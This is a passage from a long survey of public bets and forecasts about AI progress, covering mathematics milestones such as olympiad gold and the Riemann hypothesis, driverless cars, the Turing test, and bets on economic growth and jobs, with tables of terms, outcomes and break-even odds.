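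**APPS.** The coding milestone, by contrast, was easier than Barnett had thought. He learned from a DeepMind paper that a program could pass all of a problem's tests without being correct. But AI companies moved on to other coding benchmarks and mostly stopped reporting APPS scores. This was the weird event that Barnett had said might save him, though it happened with only some of the benchmarks. Models had improved enormously at programming by 2026, so the missing score is very little evidence of what they could do.

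**Training cost.** Barnett wrote in his retrospective that he would easily lose this item if training compute kept doubling every six months. Training compute grew very fast, but probably not fast enough for him to lose. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest known runs of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost roughly half a billion dollars. That is about half the required cost and 1/2,000 of the required operations.

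The terms referred to the cost of a single training run at cloud prices, adjusted for inflation. Some readers thought they covered any billion-dollar computer that a company used for training, which several companies had by 2025, but Barnett had rejected that reading in 2023.

**Dishes.** The robot had to work at close to human speed, with an error rate below 1%, in kitchens where nobody had programmed its movements in advance. By the end of 2025, companies had published videos of humanoid robots loading dishwashers, but none had demonstrated anything close to this.

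The terms of the Tesla bet required the company to publish an error rate that included mistakes a human driver had stepped in to prevent. Tesla's published figures counted collisions that happened under human supervision, which is a much easier standard. In his retrospective, Barnett wondered what he had been thinking, since 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime, but he was too hard on himself.

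The same people made all seven forecasts on the same date and with the same deadline, so differences in the bettors' skill or the time allowed can't explain why only some milestones were reached. The list is therefore the cleanest comparison between fields in the betting record. It suggests that AI advanced much faster in mathematics than at physical tasks. The comparison within software is less clear, because a faulty answer key and a neglected test probably kept two milestones open.

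The list also shows how much the design of a bet can affect a tally. In 2022 a reader who worked with robots predicted that none of the seven items would happen by 2026, though he was unsure about Tesla. He turned down an offer to bet on his views. He was wrong about both mathematics milestones and, on the reading above, right about the other five. Seven separate bets at even odds would have gone 5–2 to the skeptics, but a single bet on whether at least two items would happen counts as a win for the optimists.

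## Bets on mathematics

Both milestones that decided the 2022 offer were in mathematics. Two other money bets were also about mathematics, as was a pair of forecasts that people often call a bet, though nobody staked money on them.

### Two forecasts of an olympiad gold medal

The forecasts came out of an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would become powerful. In November 2021 they struggled to find a disagreement that events would settle within a few years. They eventually chose the question of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who had never worked on AI for mathematics, looked up past problems and medal thresholds before he gave 8%. Yudkowsky spent less time on it and said at least 16%. Christiano published the forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He invited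 Yudkowsky to raise his, and then treated it as exactly 16%.

The winner would get only what Christiano called "epistemic credit", which would be a factor of two if Yudkowsky won. One reader illustrated this with play money. Each man starts with 1,000 units, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If no AI does, Christiano ends up with 1,037 and Yudkowsky with 963, which is almost even.

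Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, but some others did not. Early in a Manifold market on the question, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also had to decide what would count. They started from the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest for AI systems, which required developers to release their system openly before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky dropped this requirement, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle". Christiano agreed to accept proofs in ordinary language, but he commented on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on.

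In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the students' time limits. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Official olympiad graders marked Google's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Neither company had released its model, so Yudkowsky would have lost under the original open-source rule.

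Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true, and the Manifold market resolved to yes. A copy of the market marked "N/A" and dated December 9 is a sweepstakes version that Manifold canceled, and does not reflect the outcome.

Christiano did better on a second forecast. He had put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and neither model solved the hardest problem in 2025. Google's earlier system AlphaProof had solved a very hard problem in 2024, but it took longer than students are allowed. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem, so we can't compare the two men on this question.

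### How much the gold medal revealed

Christiano had also written in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but the increase would be smaller if the AI won without solving the hardest problems. He thought luck would matter a lot, because over several olympiads, one would probably have problems that happened to suit a machine.

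The 2025 olympiad looks like such a year. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated the five problems that the models solved at 5 to 25, which is easy to medium, and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below.

AI systems could already handle problems of that difficulty. In May 2025 Google had announced that a version of Gemini solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof's best result in 2024 was on a problem rated 40. The sixth problem of 2025 was far harder than anything an AI had solved. A model somewhat better than its predecessors would probably have scored 35, and so would a much better one. Epoch AI thought the real advance was reliability, since each model had only one chance to submit its proofs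 and made no logical errors in five of them.

This is a good argument about what people could learn in July 2025, but it does little to reduce the credit Yudkowsky deserves. He and Christiano made their forecasts in early 2022, when no AI was close to winning gold. If the skills needed for gold already existed by May 2025, that is still within the period they were forecasting.

The narrow margin is a better reason for caution. If each model had scored one point lower, both would have won silver, which Christiano had said would not surprise him. But a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems, so the result probably wasn't a fluke.

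### The $500 olympiad bet

In 2023, the blogger azsantosk bet Michael Vassar that an AI would win an olympiad gold medal. He thought there was a lot of room for better ways of searching for a proof, because the AI programs of the time usually threw away their partial work and started again when they failed to solve a problem.

The terms required the AI to take the most recent olympiad, so that it couldn't have already seen the problems. One reader also wanted to exclude any AI trained on old contest problems, and gave such an AI a 30 to 35% chance of winning. azsantosk replied that human contestants practice on old problems too. Under the stricter rule, Google's model might not have qualified, because the company had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about the olympiad.

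After AlphaProof reached silver level in July 2024, azsantosk wrote that he would very likely win. The gold scores a year later met his terms. Vassar doesn't seem to have conceded publicly, so by a strict standard the bet is only near-settled, but there is hardly any doubt that azsantosk won.

### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

The bet between Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu was about mathematical research, where a single problem can take years. Olympiad problems take a good student an hour or two, and somebody already knows the answers.

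It began on March 9, 2025, when Litt posted a thread on X that made fun of extravagant predictions about AI. It would smell flowers for you, he wrote, and "be the flower too". Besiroglu joined the discussion and proposed a bet. He staked $250 that by March 2030 the best AI models would be able to write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics* was publishing in 2025. Litt staked $750 that they would not. (Number theory is the study of whole numbers, and especially of primes.)

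Besiroglu wrote in the description of his Manifold market that the AI must work autonomously, without "detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics research". The limit of $100,000 in computing per paper was a rough guess at what it costs to have a top mathematician write one. The journal didn't have to accept the papers, because Litt would judge their quality himself.

Litt clarified the terms in the comments. He understood the bet to be about an ability, so one lucky paper would not be enough. But he said traders should expect a yes if, before 2030, an AI autonomously proved something as big as the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. He wasn't sure how he would rule if AI could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. In unclear cases, he said, he would lean toward Besiroglu.

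That promise matters because Litt was judging a bet in which he had $750 at stake. It also made the bet somewhat easier for Besiroglu to win than it would have been under the written terms alone.

While settling the terms of the bet, Litt wrote that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, but was quite unlikely to produce one "on its own".

### From the bet to the concession

The olympiad results of July 2025 impressed Litt but didn't persuade him that he would lose his bet. In comments reprinted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while he had recently solved one he had been thinking about since 2017. But he thought AI would probably overcome many or all of the obstacles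 within his career.

By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. In the statement that Marginal Revolution excerpted, he wrote that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He thought this misjudgment had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their claims. He also doubted that any part of mathematical research was permanently out of AI's reach, though he still thought the models were less original than the best mathematicians.

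A stronger result came in July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about polynomials. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Litt posted at two in the morning that he couldn't stop laughing. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers called the result amazing but noted that finding a counterexample is not the same as building a grand theory.

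On August 1, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had solved or made major progress on ten long-standing problems. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Litt called it "a big deal". Litt conceded within days, less than 18 months into a five-year bet.

Astra's results did not meet the terms, and Litt didn't say they did. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists problems in geometry, group theory, combinatorics and several other fields, but none in number theory. The other terms seem easier to meet. OpenAI wrote that the model generated the mathematical arguments itself, and that people then used it to help turn them into manuscripts. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing. That figure excludes other major problems that OpenAI tried and failed to solve, but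 at $100,000 per paper, the terms would allow $1 million for ten papers, or 500 times as much.

Within a day of the announcement, Alpöge reported that Fable had solved five of the same ten problems, working autonomously from a generic prompt and without internet access. This was some evidence that the ability was repeatable, though Fable's test was easier than Astra's in one way, because by then people knew that an AI could solve these problems.

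Litt had no financial reason to concede early. If he had waited until 2030, he would have lost the same $750 at worst, and he might have won $250. His concession is therefore good evidence that he thought the outcome was nearly certain, although it doesn't show that the outcome had already happened.

### What Litt thinks he got wrong

In his interview with Be Giant, Litt said he had expected slower progress. When he made the bet, the models already knew an enormous amount of mathematics. A person who knew that much would almost certainly have been doing very good research, but the models weren't, so he concluded that they lacked some important abilities. They acquired those abilities much more easily than he had expected.

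Some of the abilities also turned out to be unnecessary. Litt thinks the models still lack many skills that mathematicians use but make up for this by being superhuman in other ways. John McCarthy learned something similar from his chess bet, when the programs that relied on brute force made the most progress. Both McCarthy, the optimist in his bet, and Litt, the skeptic in his, had expected a machine to need more humanlike thinking than it did.

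Litt also wrongly assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now says this is "definitely not true", and that the models' best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. In 2025 he had worried about how to rule on a similar case, an AI that excelled in only some parts of number theory. He had promised to favor Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear in this way, which helps explain his early concession.

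The same facts arguably give partial support to Litt's original view. He had said that the bet stood in for the larger question of whether the best models would have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in research. In August 2026, he said they did not yet have that advantage across mathematics as a whole. But the bet was about 2030, and he no longer expected that to last.

### Whether any result has met the terms

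Several larger results followed the concession. In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down, a spectacular result, though not in number theory. The solution, which Quanta Magazine illustrated, is a vortex.

Two later results are in the right field. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a simple estimate. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros are less than 1/2 away from the line, and in the fall of 2026, AI proved that they are at most 3/8 away. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this already gives most of what number theorists wanted from the full hypothesis.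 If the AI did this without mathematical guidance and within the budget, the result is the best candidate for meeting Besiroglu's terms, although it would still be only one paper.

Then, on November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

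Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus still predicted one in 2035, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautioned that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. One commenter on Aaronson's blog claimed to have won a penny by betting that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. The commenter didn't name the opponent, so the bet can't be included in the tally.

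The proof seems to be the kind of exceptional achievement that Litt said would decide his bet, but he had specified that the AI must do it autonomously. Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes a collaboration. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he wrote that he "guided us to the right situation" in which to try the same thing for the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him and made the suggestions that astonished him most. Claude may well have done most of the work, but Alpöge gave it detailed mathematical guidance, which the terms rule out.

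Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, went further and argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The letter doesn't establish that, because it describes Alpöge guiding Claude, and nobody has shown what Claude would have done without him.

The cost is also unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. The proof may easily have cost more than the bet's budget of $100,000, which would come to just over half a cent per line of the finished code and would also have to cover all the failed attempts.

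A smaller problem is that the bet asks for papers, and Alpöge did not release the proof as a traditional research paper, as TechSpot noted in *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Litt probably wouldn't have refused to pay over that, given the exception he had made for the Riemann hypothesis.

| Term of the bet | OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
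|---|---|---|
| In number theory | No | Yes |
| As good as a 2025 *Annals* paper | Probably, for at least some | Yes |
| No detailed mathematical guidance | Apparently met | Not met |
| At most $100,000 of computing per paper | Probably met | Not disclosed |
| Written as a paper | Yes, with human help | No |

Neither result meets every term of the bet, but they fall short on different terms. The August results show an AI doing serious research with little help, and the November proof shows that AI can contribute to number theory at the highest level. It would be surprising if no model could do both at once by March 2030, so Litt was very probably right to concede.

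The bet is still best recorded as conceded in August 2026, with its terms not yet met, and the Riemann proof does not change that to "settled". A mathematician and an AI found the proof together, which Litt had said was quite likely to happen when he made the bet.

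## Bets on driverless cars, jobs, growth and general intelligence

Bets on driverless cars, jobs and economic growth are mostly about whether people will put an ability to use, which can take years longer than acquiring it. An AI has to find a proof only once, but a driverless taxi has to work every day, in rain and around roadworks, at a price people will pay and with official permission.

Skeptics have done well in bets on driverless cars, but few of the documented wagers have both a clear result and two named bettors. Much of the skeptics' reputation for winning bets on AI comes from failed predictions that nobody bet on.

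### Driverless-car bets that have ended

In early 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made similar bets about a dozen times. In *Self-driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023), he reported that he had lost. He thought only Phoenix might have met the terms. His readers argued about other cities where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, or its rival Cruise was operating or about to start, but the most generous count came to only eight.

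Christiano doesn't name his opponents or the stakes, so these bets fail the entry rule, as the penny bet on the Riemann hypothesis does. They are more believable than the penny bet because people rarely invent their own losses, and a compiler could reasonably list them in a separate column. They would still make only one or two entries rather than twelve, because almost all the opponents bet on the same question. Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes.

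Christiano had given ten cities a 60% chance. In hindsight, he thought he should have said 30 to 40%, since he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Later events fit that view. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The tenth city therefore came after roughly ten and a half years instead of seven and a half, a much smaller miss than McCarthy's chess forecast. In 2023 Christiano also told a reader that his new median for ten large cities was about the start of 2026, two and a half years away, which was nearly right.

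He also says that almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and that the three people who worked on the technology thought it was crazy. This contradicts the common story that everyone in the 2010s expected driverless cars soon.

An older bet is better documented. In November 2010 the technology writer Tim Lee and the economics journalist Ryan Avent argued on Twitter about whether Avent's infant daughter would ever need to learn to drive. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) gives the terms of their bet. Lee bet $500 that on the daughter's 16th birthday, in 2026, a person without a license would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, and nobody was allowed to help guide it, from inside or "over the air".

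The girl had already been born when they made the bet, so she turned 16 by early November 2026 at the latest. By then, Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five areas, which ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. None of them is near the route. Neither man seems to have announced a result, so the bet is only near-settled, but Lee has clearly won.

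Lee's wider forecast was less accurate. He doubted that self-driving cars would be available to consumers before the 2030s, but Waymo gave 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Lee's reasons for betting were largely legal. In a passage that National Review reprinted, he argued that juries would punish a rich manufacturer even if its cars were safer than human drivers, and that timid regulators would delay approval beyond 2026. He was partly right. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways after incidents that, according to the company, caused no injuries or collisions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But the regulator wasn't simply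 being timid, because the cars still lacked an ability they needed. Three had driven into a closed work zone, and earlier attempts to fix the problem had failed.

Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked forecasters on Metaculus whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 27, 2024, a proposition taken from Long Bets, a site for long-term public wagers. The cars were not available by then, although the robotaxi company Zoox opened its service there to the public less than 16 months later. Long Bets also publishes predictions that nobody has challenged, so a compiler would need to confirm that someone took the other side before counting this as a bet.

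The best-known failed prediction in the field is Elon Musk's 2019 claim that there would be a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. The investor Kai-Fu Lee promised to eat the cars if Musk was right, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed to join him. Lee and Brooks were on the same side and Musk had staked nothing, so this was not a bet, although The Next Web's *Why two world-renowned AI experts might have to eat a million Tesla* called it one. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023) still put the number of such cars at "solidly zero".

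In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Nobody bet against him, but this was good forecasting by a skeptic. He declared himself right in the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), because he couldn't see Waymo going from about ten cities to fifty in a single year. Waymo had reached 15 metropolitan areas by November, and would have to more than triple that in 2027 to prove him wrong.

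The claim that skeptics win bets on deployment has some support, but mainly from one technology. Lee's $500 bet is the only one of these wagers with two named bettors.

### What "all conditions" requires

The best-known open bet on driverless cars has much stricter terms than Christiano's. In March 2022 John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, that fully autonomous cars would be commercially available in major cities by January 1, 2030. Atwood bet against it, though he says he would be delighted to lose. The loser will give $10,000 to a charity of the winner's choice.

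The cars must meet level 5 of a standard from the engineering body SAE. Level 5 removes the limits on level 4 cars, which drive themselves only in certain conditions, such as within a mapped area or in some kinds of weather. Atwood writes in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* that the car must perform every driving task "under all conditions", except in natural disasters or emergencies. The journey must require "zero human attention or interaction", and "major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States.

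By late 2026, location was no longer the main obstacle. Waymo operated in at least five of the ten biggest cities, and in October it announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could use the service in two of them, San Antonio and San Diego. But the service was level 4 and fell short of Carmack's terms in several ways.

On November 11, when California imposed its ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market. It was the second such halt of the year, after one that lasted from May to the end of July. Passengers can still cross the city on ordinary streets, but a car that can't take the freeway doesn't work under all conditions.

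Snow is another problem. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) reported that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that the company was still working on snowier winters. The level describes what the car can do wherever it is, so snow seems to matter even if Carmack argues that one of the ten cities is enough and points to Los Angeles.

It is debatable whether a storm falls under the exception for emergencies. At 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, 2026, Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service because of forecasts of heavy storms and unusually high tides. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel during the bad weather. Carmack could call that an emergency. But the mayor had advised people to use that same Monday for errands and holiday travel,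 and human drivers were still on the road after the robotaxis had stopped.

Waymo's staff can't steer its cars remotely, but they can send instructions to a car that needs help, such as to ignore a traffic light during a power cut. In the third quarter of 2026 they helped its California cars about 162,000 times, or four times per 100 rides. But the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. If the need for help was spread evenly over all miles, it arose during only about two rides in 100.

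Whether that breaks the terms depends on whose attention counts. Carmack could say that "zero human attention" refers to the passenger, who can sleep through the trip, while Atwood could say it covers everyone. Brooks, who takes the strict view, points out that Waymo also relies on customer agents and on gig workers who come to shut doors that passengers leave open. Lee and Avent avoided the problem in 2010 by ruling out help over the air. Atwood did not name a judge in his post to settle the question.

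A reader can easily miss how much these details matter. When Carmack announced his bet, the creator of Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* described it as a very similar proposition. But that market required only a service open to the general public, which a level 4 company can provide. The same cars, in late 2026, give different answers under different wordings:

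| Proposition | Original deadline | True by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ride services in ten US cities (Christiano) | July 2023 | Yes, since 2026 |
| Commercially available in Las Vegas (Long Bets) | May 2024 | Yes, since 2025 or 2026 |
| Washington to Philadelphia, asleep and without remote help (Avent) | 2026 | No |
| Level 5 in a top-ten city (Carmack) | January 2030 | No |

Atwood is the favorite. A June 2025 ChatGPT summary in his forum thread, also called *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, favored him too, with the caveat that momentum might shift to Carmack if, by 2027, driverless services were spreading to more cities and handling bad weather. The services have spread quickly but still stop for storms.

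Carmack also needs someone to want to sell a level 5 car, and better technology may not be enough to make that happen. A taxi company can do good business while closing for a few stormy days a year and keeping some staff on call, and removing those last limits may cost more than it earns. Money is already a concern at level 4. In the third quarter of 2026, 48% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, up from 41% in the previous quarter, and the company has to pay for remote help on those miles too. California also won't reopen its freeways to Waymo until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Any of these problems could delay Carmack's win by years after a car can first drive almost anywhere.

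Propositions about use therefore settle slowly, because they combine several requirements and come true only when the last one is met. This also limits what we can learn from a skeptic's win. Atwood's stated reason for betting was the difficulty of the problem, and he will have been right about that if he wins because no car can drive in snow. But he could also win because nobody bothered to certify a car that can, in which case he will have been right only about the date.

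### Bets on general intelligence

The oldest open bet in the record dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In the test, judges converse in writing with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. Each man staked $10,000 for charity.

Their version of the Turing test is much harder than a short chat. Each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The machine must pass as human with at least two of the judges. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a Metaculus question about the bet, and in October 2025 forecasters there gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

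Even though this bet is about an ability, the ability alone is not enough to settle it. Somebody also has to organize the test and prepare a machine for it. AI companies have little commercial reason to do that, since they generally train their chatbots to say that they are AIs. Kurzweil and Kapor, however, have a public reason to make sure the test happens.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to remove such obstacles from their bet. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI when they agreed on it in December 2024. He wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe them, the tasks are:

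- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without making things up
- master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
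- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check

The AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. The two men excluded physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on robots. They also told the judges not to count a task as failed merely because no company had tried it. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, and they suggest a limit of $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. The product doesn't have to be sold or approved by a regulator.

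The result may still come late, because the judges may take months to decide and will need to agree on what makes a screenplay worthy of an Oscar. Daniel Litt, who made his own bet with Besiroglu a few months later, raised concerns about the last task. The clarified version requires an AI to correctly translate all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Brundage's position has improved in the nearly two years since. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that AI can write formal mathematics at enormous scale, although translating other people's papers is a different job. If AI manages that and the first six tasks, Brundage has seven and needs only one more, from the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. The judges might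 accept OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a discovery of Nobel caliber, if they count mathematics as science. But he has little room for error, because even the tasks that sound easiest demand reliability. For example, an AI that writes excellent obituaries but occasionally invents a fact fails the obituary task.

Brundage must give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI falls short, and Marcus must give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it succeeds. Brundage therefore breaks even if the probability of success is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. Each has also promised to donate his own amount even if he wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. The break-even probability is still 91% if Brundage cares equally about where each dollar goes.

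At those odds, a loss for Brundage would be strong evidence against great confidence in AI, but much weaker evidence against a belief that it would probably succeed. For example, a skeptic might have given AI a 10% chance of doing the eight tasks, while two other forecasters gave it 70% and 95%. If AI falls short, the result favors the skeptic over the 95% forecaster by a factor of 18 (90/5), but over the 70% forecaster by a factor of only 3 (90/30).

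A loss for Marcus would also be hard to interpret, because he needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even on average. He and Brundage added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

### Bets on growth and jobs

The largest stakes are on economic growth. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X, and within two days five people had agreed to terms, which *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from an optimist, the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of two other optimists, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who staked $25,000 each.

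The optimists win if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Ordinary growth is about 2% a year. The baseline is the highest level output per person had reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound after a recession doesn't count. If output per person falls from 100 to 85 and then climbs back to 100, it has grown by almost 18%, but the optimists would need it to reach 115. MacAskill added a clause that only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

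These are three bets on one proposition, with $300,000 at stake, two-thirds of it Ho's.

The optimists break even if the probability of such growth is 20%, and the result will be informative mainly if the growth happens. Suppose one of them gave it a 30% chance and a skeptic gave it 2%. A boom would be 15 times as likely under the optimist's forecast as under the skeptic's, while the absence of a boom would be only 1.4 times (98/70) as likely under the skeptic's forecast as under the optimist's.

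Growth also depends on much more than what AI can do. Businesses have to reorganize their work around it, and some of what people want still has to be built, grown or moved by hand. Bryan Caplan made this argument when he announced his bet with Holden Karnofsky on the world economy. He thinks AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. One way Karnofsky can win is for world output to quadruple between 2024 and 2044, which requires growth of about 7% a year. That is less abrupt than growth of 15% in one year, but it has to last much longer.

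Unemployment is a poorer measure of AI's progress. In May 2025 Vasco Grilo, who mostly thinks of AI as a normal technology, made a bet with David Manheim, a superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts). Grilo bet that the US unemployment rate would not rise above 8% by about the middle of 2027. He staked $2,000 against Manheim's $1,000, so Manheim would break even on average if the chance of unemployment rising above 8% were one in three.

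Manheim said he expected AI to advance quickly, but was also pessimistic about US economic policy and thought a recession increasingly likely. He thought the bet was close to fair and wanted to put his views on the record. An ordinary recession could win him the bet, since unemployment was above 8% for years after the 2008 financial crisis. He could also lose even if AI became extremely capable, because employers can be slow to replace people, and people who lose their jobs may find others. The entry rule requires a bet to be about what AI can do, and this one hardly is. The growth bet is a better proxy, since it is hard to think of anything except AI that could raise output per person by 15% in a year.

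For the same reason, the tally should exclude bets on share prices or company revenue. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) bet $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They define a crash as at least two of three outcomes: very low annual revenue at OpenAI, very low annual revenue at Anthropic, or a collapse in Nvidia's sales to data centers. Remmelt, who bet on the crash, will almost certainly lose. But the result is a poor measure of AI's capabilities, because investors can overpay for a technology that works and a company can make money from one that disappoints its researchers.

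The break-even points of the open bets range from 20% to 91%:

| Skeptic v. optimist | Deadline | Skeptic's stake | Optimist's stake | Optimist breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo v. Manheim | About mid-2027 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 33% |
| Marcus v. Brundage | End of 2027 | $2,000 | $20,000 | 91% |
| Kapor v. Kurzweil | End of 2029 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| Atwood v. Carmack | January 2030 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
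| Moll v. MacAskill | End of 2033 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| Ho v. Albanie and Cohen | End of 2033 | $200,000 | $50,000 | 20% |

The table omits Freddie deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander because Alexander doesn't seem to have accepted it. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that Alexander "balked", but the summary is machine-written and also says the two made a wager. One reader of deBoer's post mentioned making a similar, simpler bet with the AI Futures team, which is known for forecasting very rapid progress. The table omits that bet too, because the bettor's name and the terms are unknown.

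In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet $5,000 that the US economy would still be roughly normal on February 14, 2029. *zeshen's Shortform* lists several of his conditions. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 must be working or looking for work. No occupational category may lose half its jobs. Inflation-adjusted output must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level, and there are limits on how fast productivity may grow.

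Some readers thought these limits absurdly generous to deBoer. He replied that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits that some other catastrophe wouldn't breach.

DeBoer would also have to be right about every condition. Even if there were only five, each with an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold 59% of the time. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, and traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put it at 61%. Both Kling and zeshen singled out the condition on occupations, because a small occupational category could shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 without much effect on the economy.

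Kling thought deBoer would probably win over three years but expected many or all of deBoer's conditions to fail within six or eight years. If Kling is right, deBoer could have won the bet and still been wrong about AI.

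## Counting the wins and testing them against chance

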